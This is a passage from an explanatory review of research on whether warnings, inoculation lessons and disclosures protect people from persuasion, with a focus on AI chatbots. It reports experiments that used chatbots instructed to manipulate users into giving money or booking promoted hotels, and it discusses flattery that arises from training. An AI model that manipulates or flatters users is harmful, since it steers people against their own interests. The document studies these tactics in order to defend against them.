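Other features of the experiments make them an uncertain guide to chatbots. Many of the participants were students, and the message was a fixed text or recording, so a listener who thought of a good objection could hold on to it unanswered. A chatbot can answer each objection as the user raises it, and most of the conversation then takes place after she has used up the objections that the warning gave her time to prepare.

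### Agreeing before the message arrives

Another 20 studies measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. In these studies, people instead shifted toward the message's position, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

People shifted strongly toward the message when they expected it to come from an expert (0.71, in 12 studies), but not when they expected a peer (−0.04, in three studies). The shift was larger than in the expert studies (0.88) when they heard that the message had persuaded previous audiences. In experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people personally, those with a lot at stake shifted away from the message by 0.31.

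Wood and Quinn favor an explanation that McGuire and Millman proposed in 1965. People who expect to lose an argument feel gullible, and they can avoid that feeling by moving toward the other side before the message comes, so that it hardly seems to have changed their minds. Wood and Quinn concede that few of the studies measured what people felt, so they had to infer the motive from the pattern of results.

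Warned people's shift in attitude before hearing a message did not last once researchers announced that they had cancelled it. Their attitudes were then about the same as everyone else's (a difference of 0.08, in seven studies). In two experiments that also told some people about a message they would not hear themselves, those people did not shift significantly either. These results count against a simpler, Bayesian explanation, that people shift a little because an expert's disagreement is evidence that they are wrong. That evidence would remain whether or not they heard the message. People also weren't simply trying to look reasonable in front of others, since the shift appeared when they recorded their opinions privately on a questionnaire.

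McGuire and Millman measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, and again after the message. At the first measurement, warned people had moved toward the message's position by 0.24 standard deviations, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. At the second, they were exactly as persuaded as people who had received no warning. The topics, such as how hard it would be to cure cancer, had little to do with the participants' own lives, which may be why the warning did not protect them.

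These early shifts can make a notice look protective when it isn't. Suppose two users both rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and both rate it at 50 after talking to a chatbot. One of them sees a warning first, and her rating rises to 44 before she fills in the "before" questionnaire. The researchers will record a change of 6 points for her and 10 for the other user, and will wrongly conclude that the warning protected her. They can avoid this error by measuring opinions before the notice appears, or by comparing final opinions between randomly assigned groups.

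### Busy people and people who feel immune

In the studies so far, people were told what the persuader wanted. In ordinary life they often have to work it out, and they do this less well when they are mentally busy. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied a salesperson who flatters a customer. Some participants played the customer, who has to follow the conversation and decide what to buy, while others only observed. When the salesperson's motive was easy to see, as with a compliment before the sale, both groups grew suspicious. When it was harder to see, the observers still recognized it, but the customers judged the salesperson to be more sincere than the observers did.

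The customers presumably knew as much about selling as the observers did, but they had less attention to spare for applying it. People using an assistant are in a similar position, because they are busy with a task of their own. When the salesperson's motive was easy to see, busy customers did use what they knew. Campbell and Kirmani's result therefore gives some support to disclosure, since a notice makes the motive easy to see. It gives less support to a notice that users read once and later forget. The result also concerns how people judged the salesperson, and Ibrahim and colleagues found with flattering chatbots that such judgments can change while people accept just as much influence.

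People may also understand a warning but think that it applies to somebody else, which Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) called the illusion of invulnerability. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, they taught students to ask whether an authority figure in an advertisement was a real expert on the product or, for instance, a model dressed as one. In their first study, the lesson made advertisements with bogus authorities less persuasive and those with real ones more persuasive, a discernment that the forewarning experiments had not shown. In a second study, the effect lasted beyond the session and carried over to advertisements the students had not seen before.

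The third study targeted the illusion itself. Students first rated an advertisement that used a bogus authority. The researchers then asked some of them to look back at their rating, and pointed out that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. Other students only read a general statement that everyone is vulnerable to such tactics. Students who had been shown their own mistake resisted later bogus authorities, but the general statement added little resistance.

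A typical behaviour warning resembles the general statement. "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" applies to users at large and doesn't show a particular user that she has already fallen for it. An assistant could in principle show her, for example by deliberately giving her a wrong answer when she first uses it and then telling her it was wrong, but this would be closer to training than to a notice. Sagarin and colleagues' lesson also taught a rule for telling real experts from false ones, and users have no equally simple rule for telling deserved agreement from flattery.

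### When the warning fades faster than the message

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the first few minutes. Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the message. One study in their postmessage sample measured attitudes again two weeks later, but they excluded those measurements because they had no others to compare them with. Research on the sleeper effect gives some idea of what may happen afterward.

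The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first had reason to doubt. Carl Hovland and his colleagues came across it during the Second World War, when they showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. They compared the opinions of soldiers who had and had not seen it, some after five days and others after nine weeks, and found a larger difference at nine weeks. Hovland first guessed that the soldiers had forgotten the message's source. In later experiments, people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so he proposed instead that they no longer connected it with what they had learned.

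Another explanation is that the effects of the message and of the reason for doubting it both fade, but at different speeds. In a hypothetical example, a speech moves people 20 points and a warning about the speaker reduces that by 15, leaving a net shift of 5. A month later, the speech's effect has fallen to 12 points and the warning's to 3, so the net shift is 9. People who heard the warning are now more persuaded than they were right after the speech, although they have heard nothing new.

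The sleeper effect has replicated poorly. In the 1970s, Gillig and Greenwald ran seven experiments without finding it. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, 1988) later reported it under narrower conditions. Across 17 experiments, it appeared mostly when people learned the reason for doubt after the message, and not when they learned it first. Kumkale and Albarracín reached a similar conclusion in a 2004 meta-analysis, and also found that the effect was stronger when both the message and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message. High stakes may therefore make a warning more effective at first but, if the warning comes after the message, also make a sleeper effect more likely later.

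This suggests that a notice shown before a conversation would protect users better than a label at the end, or a news story months later about what the assistant had been instructed to promote.

The dispute over replication, though, matters less for judging disclosure than it seems to. Pratkanis and colleagues distinguish the sleeper effect proper from a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between the groups closes without either group becoming more persuaded over time. If the speech in the example had retained only 8 points of its effect, the warned group would have stayed at 5 while an unwarned group fell from 20 to 8. The warning would then have reduced persuasion by 15 points on the day but by only 3 points a month later.

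Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) found a similar pattern with warnings on false political headlines. A warning shown before the headline greatly reduced belief at first. Two weeks later, participants saw the headlines again without the warnings, and many believed them despite having known they were false. Warnings shown before the headline still worked slightly better than warnings given at other times.

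## Experiments that trained people to resist persuasion

A forewarning tells people that a persuasion attempt is coming and leaves them to find their own defense. Inoculation also gives them part of the defense by showing them a weakened version of the persuasive message and its refutation. Most inoculation experiments taught people how to answer particular claims or how to spot the tactics behind misinformation. In one small trial, Fan and colleagues instead taught people how developers train a language model.

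### A weakened attack and its refutation

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the early 1960s. He worked with what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that hardly anyone disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Because people never hear arguments against these beliefs, they feel certain but have no practice in defending them. McGuire compared such people to someone who grew up in a germ-free environment and needs a weak dose of a virus to build resistance.

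An inoculation against persuasion has two parts. The first is threat, the realization that a belief is open to attack, which can come from an explicit warning or an unexpected objection. The second is refutation, which shows how to answer the objection. A notice such as "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" provides at most the threat.

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested whether giving people more reasons for a belief protects it as well as refuting objections to it. He gave 168 students messages of about 600 words on health truisms and told them that he was testing their analytic thinking. For the truism that everyone should see a doctor once a year, a supportive message gave reasons such as that check-ups catch illness early. A refutation raised two objections, such as that check-ups for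 everyone would swamp medical facilities, and answered them. The attack that followed used either those two objections or two new ones. Students who read nothing on a truism rated their agreement with it at 12.44 on average, on a scale from 1 to 15.

| What students read before the attack | Agreement after an attack with the refuted objections | Agreement after an attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
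| Nothing | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutation | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The attack alone lowered agreement by 2.5 points. Supporting arguments prevented about a quarter of that loss. Refutation prevented nearly all of it when students had already seen the objections answered, but none of it when the objections were new. Against new objections, combining the two defenses worked best, preventing about half the loss. McGuire had predicted this because he thought students dismiss supporting arguments as obvious until a refutation shows them that the belief is less secure than they assumed.

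The supporting arguments raised agreement to 13.48 before the attack, more than any other treatment, but protected it least when the attack came. A researcher who measured only how confident people felt after the lesson would have mistaken these arguments for the best defense.

Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire had run with Demetrios Papageorgis. They used 679 Dutch students and left two to seven days between the lesson and the attack. Agreement fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among untreated students, who had read nothing. Inoculation therefore prevented a little over a third of the loss. This benefit may be smaller than it seems, because the inoculated students agreed slightly less before the attack, perhaps because the objections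 in the lesson had partly persuaded them. Their agreement fell by 0.82 points less than that of untreated students, but ended only 0.60 points higher. On one of the two topics, the benefits of antibiotics, they did not resist the attack reliably better than untreated students.

Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted persuasion better than untreated people by about 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had read supporting arguments by about 0.22. The first figure is barely larger than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for simple forewarnings. The comparison slightly favors forewarnings, which came at most 15 minutes before the message, while inoculation often had to last for days. Even so, it gives no reason to expect inoculation to work several times better than a simple forewarning.

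Banas and Rains also found that refutation protected people about equally well against old and new objections, unlike in McGuire's experiment. This matters for chatbots because nobody can list a chatbot's arguments in advance. Resistance did not increase reliably with the amount of threat people felt or with their personal involvement, and it declined after about two weeks.

McGuire's method doesn't fit most uses of an assistant, though. It protects a belief that a person already holds, and a user who asks which mattress to buy may not have a belief to protect. It also protects false beliefs as readily as true ones. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to detect tuberculosis. Health authorities have since abandoned that advice, and an inoculated student would have been slower to accept their reasons.

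### Teaching tactics

Prebunking teaches people the tactics that many misleading claims share, so it doesn't require predicting particular claims. Fransen and colleagues regard this as a different process from the one in McGuire's experiments. The students in those experiments gained reasons to keep a belief, whereas prebunking teaches people to recognize manipulation, which may not stop them from believing the claim.

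The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news outlet and gains followers by using tactics such as impersonating an official account, stirring up anger or inventing a conspiracy. In studies of the game, people rate the reliability of social media posts or headlines before and after playing, and they rate the manipulative ones as less reliable afterwards. *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025) reports that Maertens repeated an early study of the game and found a larger effect.

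Maertens and colleagues also measured how long the effect lasts, using people who played Tetris as the comparison group. The effect held for at least three months when they tested players at regular intervals, but it was no longer significant after two months without testing. The repeated tests probably acted as practice.

Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) condensed the lesson into videos of about 90 seconds, each on one tactic, such as emotional language, false dichotomies or scapegoating. In six randomized experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognizing the tactics. The researchers then ran the videos as ads on YouTube. Komissarov (2026) reports in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that they reached about 5.4 million users at roughly $0.05 per view. Within a day, YouTube showed some viewers a one-question test. The share who identified the tactic was about 5 percentage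 points higher than in a comparison group that had not seen the video.

If about half of people answer such a question correctly, a 5-point gain is 0.1 standard deviations, which is very small. One viewer in 20 answered correctly because of the video, at a cost of only about a dollar for each additional correct answer. But viewers only had to name a tactic just after a lesson on it. The test didn't measure what they believed or how long they remembered the lesson.

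### Doubting falsehoods or doubting everything

After playing *Bad News*, people might rate false headlines as less reliable only because they have become more suspicious of all headlines. Signal detection theory separates this general suspicion from discernment. One common measure of discernment is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, which is 50% for someone who is guessing. If a player rates every headline one point lower than before, this percentage doesn't change because the headlines stay in the same order. It rises only if the player's ratings separate true headlines from false ones better than before.

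Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used this approach to reanalyze earlier tests of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and false items were comparable, they found that players had become more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling true items from false ones.

A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 33 experiments with 37,075 participants and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more distrustful overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls it a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. It is the better guide to inoculation in general, because it draws on far more data and uses the same kind of method as the critics did. It doesn't show that every game or video improves discernment without adding distrust, so new lessons about AI still need testing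 with good advice as well as bad.

The result also depends on what people are trying to discern. Many of the experiments used invented posts that did or did not contain a tactic, so anyone who learned to spot the tactic would do well. Pennycook and colleagues (2024) instead used headlines based on real true and false news, and separately varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. In five studies with 7,286 people, inoculation helped participants identify emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at this only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy, because they then believed more of the true headlines.

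Spotting a persuasion tactic does not show whether a claim is true. The headline "Flood sweeps sleeping families to their deaths" is emotional but may well be true, while a dry report of an invented statistic contains no tactic to spot. Similarly, a user who spots an assistant's flattery still has to judge whether her business plan is any good. By analogy with Pennycook and colleagues' result, a lesson about flattery might work better with a reminder to check the advice, but their studies did not involve chatbots.

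### Playing the part of the model

*Bad News* puts people in the position of someone who spreads misinformation. Fan and colleagues put them in the position of a language model in training. Their tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has three stages:

1. In pretraining, the player continues a text by choosing the most probable next word. A score called the loss falls with each correct choice.
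2. In fine-tuning, the player copies the pattern of sample answers, even when they are wrong. After a sample suggesting that New York was once considered the US capital, the answer that counts as correct for today's capital is New York.
3. In RLHF, the player sees two acceptable answers and which of them the reward model ranks higher. Choosing the higher-ranked answer earns a reward.

The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots and decided what to do with imaginary money. The first chatbot asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second, adapted from an OpenAI test called MakeMePay, had instructions to manipulate people into handing over money for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted hotels that the website labeled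 "Featured".

| What the chatbot wanted | People who did it after the video | People who did it after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Money for no stated cause | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| A booking at a promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| All three combined | 79 of 133 (59%) | 68 of 141 (48%) |

Fan and colleagues estimated that the tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42% (odds ratio 0.58), after adjusting for chatbot type and participants' background. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 66% to 1%. The p-value of .045 is just under the usual threshold of .05, and the effect was not significant in any of the three scenarios alone.

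The result also depends on the adjustments. An unadjusted comparison of 79 out of 133 with 68 out of 141 gives a p-value of about .06. By chance, more of the LLMimic group talked to the MakeMePay chatbot, which persuaded few people in either group. If both groups had talked to the same mix of chatbots, the difference would have been about 9 percentage points, not 11. The tutorial may well work, but this trial was too small to establish that.

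The tutorial made people less likely to give to the charity as well as to the manipulative chatbot, which suggests general resistance more than discernment. The amounts they gave are somewhat more consistent with discernment. Those who donated to charity gave more on average after the tutorial ($72, against $63 after the video), so the average across everyone who talked to the charity chatbot was about $50 with the tutorial and $47 without it. The MakeMePay chatbot got an average of $11 from people who had taken the tutorial and $20 from those who had not. However, only 11 people in each group gave MakeMePay anything, and the money wasn't real.

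People who had taken the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more ethical than the other group did (5.57 against 4.88 on a seven-point scale), even though fewer of them chose the hotels it promoted. Fan and colleagues see this as an encouraging sign that people can resist persuasion and still recognize when it is legitimate. That interpretation is uncertain because the truthfulness question was about whether people felt they had enough information to decide, and the social responsibility question was about their attitude to AI persuasion in general. The tutorial group had also spent longer with this chatbot (9.5 minutes against 7.0), which might explain why they felt better informed.

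It isn't clear why the tutorial worked, if it did. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. People who took it also did not feel significantly better able to notice or prevent AI's influence on them. How well-prepared people feel after a lesson may be a poor measure of how well it protects them, as with McGuire's supporting arguments.

Four of LLMimic's nine tasks concern persuasion or manipulation, including two of the three in the RLHF stage. In the RLHF lesson, players learn that models come to give persuasive answers because people prefer them, and see how a model can tailor its appeal to the individual. Users would have to work out that consequence themselves from a notice like "We trained this assistant to give answers that people rate highly." LLMimic's effect may come from the examples of persuasion and have little to do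 with RLHF.

The chatbots in the trial were also persuasive because of instructions in their system prompts. Nobody has tested whether the tutorial helps against an ordinary assistant whose flattery comes from training. A cleaner experiment would give one group the RLHF lesson with neutral examples, show another group the persuasion examples without explaining training, and then have both groups use a sycophantic assistant.

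### The price of a lesson

A lesson gives people a worked example of the tactic and some practice responding to it, and a one-line notice has no room for either. But a notice takes only a few seconds to read, while a prebunking video takes 90 seconds and *Bad News* or LLMimic takes about 15 minutes. If the effect fades within two months, as it did for *Bad News* when participants took no further tests, people would need to repeat the lesson several times a year.

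Most people would probably never start a course on resisting persuasion. Fan and colleagues paid their participants $12 an hour, and 156 of the 469 who began the study still dropped out or failed the first attention check. On YouTube, fewer than one in five people shown a prebunking video watched at least 30 seconds of it. The users who trust an assistant most may also see the least reason to take a course on resisting it.

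Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, thinks that students have to be fooled by an assistant, and suffer some small consequence, before they learn when to trust it. Sagarin and colleagues similarly found that students resisted bogus authorities better after seeing that one had fooled them. Komissarov says his proposal hasn't been tested with AI. He also compares telling students that AI makes things up to McGuire's supportive defense. The comparison isn't quite right, because McGuire's students heard that their belief was correct, while students warned about AI's errors hear that their trust may be misplaced. Such a warning resembles the threat half of an inoculation without the refutation.

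### Warnings from a second AI

Another option is to deliver the lesson when people need it, so that they don't have to remember it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a second AI system that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulative replies. It appears beside the chat as a cartoon dog that barks when it detects one of five behaviors, including flattery and favoritism toward a brand. The dog then names the suspected behavior and asks the user a question about the reply. Each warning is about a particular reply and includes no information about how or why the chatbot was trained.

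The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot behaved manipulatively at ten set points, and after each one the user could accept or reject its suggestion. At one point, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

| Help from the second AI | Steered suggestions that users followed |
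|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a significant difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the group that received these warnings, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that timely warnings that demand little effort are promising.

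The results don't show that warnings during a chat work better than a briefing beforehand. The groups were small, and the 6-point difference between the dismissable warnings and the plain briefing could easily be chance. When the groups are combined, people who had either kind of briefing followed 60% of the steered suggestions on average, and people who had either kind of warning followed 58%. These figures are about 12 and 13 points below the group without help, and neither gap looks like chance, even though that group had only 30 people. The researchers hadn't planned this calculation, but it suggests that briefings helped about as much as warnings, at least within a session of 30 to 40 minutes. The advantage of warnings should grow over the following weeks as people forget the briefing, but nobody has measured that.

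None of this help made people significantly more likely to report manipulation. Users could flag any suspicious reply, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They may have rejected suggestions without identifying what was wrong, or noticed the manipulation but not bothered to flag it. Flattery was especially hard to catch. Users flagged it 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it, the highest rate for any of the five behaviors. Following them wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a suggestion can be good even if it comes with a compliment.

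In the group with dismissable warnings, the second AI missed about one of the ten planned manipulations per person and flagged about four replies that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. By that standard, roughly a third of its warnings were false alarms. The researchers counted only how often people followed steered suggestions, so they can't tell whether the warnings also put users off good advice.

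## Experiments in which disclosure backfired

In most of the experiments so far, people received the same persuasive message whether or not they had been warned. A human adviser, however, can react to the warning. A broker who has just told a client about his commission may change what he recommends, and the client may find it awkward to turn him down. Researchers have studied these reactions to incentive disclosure by paying human advisers to give biased advice and varying whether the people they advised knew about the payment. In several experiments disclosure backfired, and people who knew about the payment received worse advice, or followed bad advice more often, than people who didn't.

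### Jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known of these experiments, and Cain gives the full results in a dissertation of the same title. Some of the 147 students were estimators, who saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds and guessed its value. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were more than $5 out. The other students were advisers, who examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read before guessing. Everyone did this for six jars.

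One group of advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one of these two groups, a note in bold type under each suggestion told the estimator about this payment arrangement.

| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
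|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The advisers' private estimates, which earned them a bonus if accurate, show how much they exaggerated. Advisers who earned more if the estimator guessed high recommended values about $3.30 above their private estimates when the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and about $7.10 above when the estimator did.

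Estimators responded to the note, but not enough to offset the advisers' higher suggestions. The suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could be due to chance. Estimators' errors grew by 30%. They earned 34 cents less per jar and the advisers earned 36 cents more, though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

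The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Students in every group undervalued the coins, so exaggerated advice pushed the average up toward the true value, even though individual guesses were less accurate. For the same reason, an estimator who sensibly discounted biased advice could end up further from the truth.

Cain therefore repeated the experiment with 261 people and four houses near the university, which had sold for about $190,400 on average. Advisers who were paid more when estimators guessed high suggested $236,100 when this was secret and $255,400 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Disclosure led estimators to take about $14,400 more off the suggestion, this time a reliable difference, but it also raised the suggestions by $19,300. Estimators earned $1.37 per house without disclosure and 87 cents with it. They kept the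 same adviser throughout, and learning some of the true prices along the way didn't reliably reduce their overestimates.

The house prices also give a rough idea of what would have happened if disclosure hadn't changed the advice. Warned estimators took about $25,600 off the advisers' suggestions. If they had taken that much off the advice given without disclosure, they would have guessed about $210,500, closer to the truth than the unwarned estimators' $221,200. Part of the larger discount was probably a response to more extreme advice, so the benefit might have been smaller. Still, most of the harm seems to have come from how disclosure changed the advisers' behavior.

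### Why advisers exaggerated more

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two ways in which disclosure can make advice more biased. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which the estate agent in the earlier example could overstate the value even more to cancel out buyers' discounts. The second proposed mechanism is moral licensing, in which disclosure eases an adviser's conscience because biased advice can seem fair once the client knows about the payment.

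The two explanations are hard to separate, because both predict more exaggeration. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found a sign of moral licensing that strategy can't explain. Each adviser recommended one of two dice to a stranger, who would roll it for a prize. Die A had better prizes, but the adviser got a roll only if the stranger chose die B. Advisers who earned a roll could then pick either die for themselves, in private. When the conflict of interest had been secret, 33% picked die A. The rest picked die B, perhaps to convince themselves that their advice was sound. After disclosure, 62% picked die A.

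By then the stranger had already chosen, so the advisers had nothing to gain from pretending. But this comparison includes only 50 advisers, and in a second experiment with bigger prizes, the difference (44% versus 65%) could easily be due to chance. Disclosure also had no reliable effect on the advisers' recommendations. In the first experiment, 77% of advisers recommended the worse die without disclosure and 88% with it.

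Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could increase or decrease advisers' bias because it made the norms they saw as applying to them more prominent. It reduced bias where the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where advisers thought that people were expected to look after themselves.

### Why warned people discounted too little

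People struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore tested whether a warning would help, using fixed suggestions so that no adviser could react to it. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. They also disclosed intent to some students, telling them that the figure came from someone trying to get an artificially high answer, or an artificially low one.

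Students who saw high figures gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations above those of students who saw low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference. The experiment had about 28 students for each kind of warning, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but the results suggest that knowing the direction of a bias is not enough to remove its effect.

People may distrust advice without discounting it at all. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, paired 97 advisers with 97 people who had to guess how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. The advisers knew the answer (409) and earned more if the guess was too high. When this payment was disclosed, their advice averaged 92 dots too high, compared with 29 when it was not. Guessers who knew about the payment said they trusted the advice less, but their guesses averaged 100 dots too high, slightly worse than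 the advice. Without disclosure, guesses averaged 14 dots too high.

One remedy is to show people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice. Cain and colleagues (2011) found that people then discounted the biased advice more adequately. For someone using an AI assistant, the equivalent might be an answer from a source with no stake in the question. Getting one takes more effort than reading a notice, and the user has to know which source is unbiased.

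### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's dice experiments, people saw the full list of prizes, so they didn't need to estimate anything, and in a pretest 98% preferred die A. To disclose their conflict, advisers had to write on the advice form that they would get a roll if the other person chose B and nothing if that person chose A. The person then chose while the adviser watched. Disclosure raised the share who took B, the worse die, from 42% to 76%.

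People who received the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable saying no. The researchers call this a panhandler effect, because disclosure turns the advice into a request for a favor, like a beggar's request made face to face. A related pressure is insinuation anxiety, the worry that refusing will look like an accusation. A patient might turn down a clinical trial for many reasons, but once the doctor has mentioned a referral fee, refusing can seem to imply that the doctor is corrupt.

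The researchers then changed how people learned of the conflict and where they made their choice.

| How people learned of the conflict and chose | Chose the worse die |
|---|---|
| Adviser disclosed it; adviser watched | 77% |
| Written instructions disclosed it; adviser knew this | 60% |
| Written instructions disclosed it; adviser didn't know | 43% |
| Adviser disclosed it; choice in private | 42% |
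| Adviser disclosed it; first choice in front of the adviser | 71% |
| The same people, after a chance to reconsider in private | 41% |

The first three rows come from one experiment and the last three from another. Trust was about equally low whoever disclosed the conflict, so disclosure by a third party still warned people while removing much of the pressure. Privacy and time to reconsider also helped, but only partly. Among people who chose in private, 42% of those told about a conflict took the worse die, compared with 12% of those who were not told.

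The prizes were mostly chocolate, drinks and gift cards, so people gave up little by being polite. But disclosure had a larger effect when the researchers more than doubled the value of the better die. In that version, 30% chose the worse die without disclosure and 75% chose it with disclosure. The wording may have mattered more than the prizes. The statement "it is in my interest that you choose die B" is close to an appeal, and a more neutral statement of the same facts might create less pressure.

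### Disclosure as a credential

Disclosing an interest can also make an adviser look well informed. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain suggested in 2012 that patients may take a drug company's payments to their doctor as a sign that the doctor is an expert on its drugs. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson studied this with blog posts in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018). Readers who saw a short, clear disclosure trusted the blogger's expertise more than readers who saw none, and found the recommendation more persuasive.

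The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. People busy with a task, like the customers in Campbell and Kirmani's study, may not do so.

### Advisers who could refuse the payment

In all the backfires so far, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein reran their dot experiment but let advisers choose how they were paid. They could take $10 if the person they advised guessed at least 100 dots too high, or $5 if the guess was accurate. When their choice would stay secret, 63% of advisers chose the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it.

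Advice became more accurate as a result, averaging 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it. The share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. Those who accepted it did not give significantly worse advice when they had to disclose it, perhaps because moral licensing is harder for someone who has chosen the conflict.

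Advisers in a third experiment could choose whether to disclose, but the person they advised was told if they stayed silent. In that group, 23% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 39% when nobody would find out. Disclosure can therefore protect people who never use the information, because it gives advisers a reason to avoid conflicts. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) builds on this to argue more broadly for policies that resolve conflicts instead of only revealing them.

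Researchers still disagree about how often disclosure helps in practice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most professionals with a conflict of interest believe they are being honest, and their clients believe it too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) reports a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. It concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

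### Patients and mortgage customers

Disclosure had smaller effects on real patients than in the laboratory experiments. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned patients to receive letters before their appointments about industry payments to their doctors. The letters made patients better informed about the payments but had no significant effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they kept the appointment. Disclosure therefore neither protected patients as intended nor backfired. The trial couldn't show whether patients were right to carry on as before, since a doctor who takes payments may still give good advice.

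The US Federal Trade Commission found harm when it tested a proposed rule requiring mortgage brokers to disclose their compensation. In a 2004 experiment, Lacko and Pappalardo asked more than 500 recent mortgage customers to compare loans. Many treated the broker's compensation as an extra cost, although the loan's stated price already included it. Disclosure made customers more likely to mistake the broker's loan for the more expensive one and to pick a costlier loan from a direct lender. It backfired because customers overcorrected for the broker's compensation and only brokers had to disclose anything, not because of anything the brokers did.

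### What a label does to unlabeled items

The direct lenders benefited because their loans came without a disclosure. News headlines without warnings can benefit in a similar way. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. The warnings reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people believed the unmarked false headlines slightly more than they would have if no headline had carried a warning, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. It disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as true, since a missing label then no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

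An assistant that labels its paid recommendations could create the same false impression about the unlabeled ones. If it recommends five hotels and marks two as sponsored, the user may assume it chose the other three neutrally, although it might have chosen them because they match a preference she mentioned. Likewise, if a warning appeared only beside replies that a detector had flagged as flattery, any flattery the detector missed could become more convincing.

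### Labels that reduce belief in the truth

Labels can also put people off accurate information. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on topics such as melanoma and hearing loss. Some participants saw the messages labeled as generated or edited by AI, although as far as the researchers knew, they were not. The label is closest to an identity disclosure, since it did not reveal anyone's aims.

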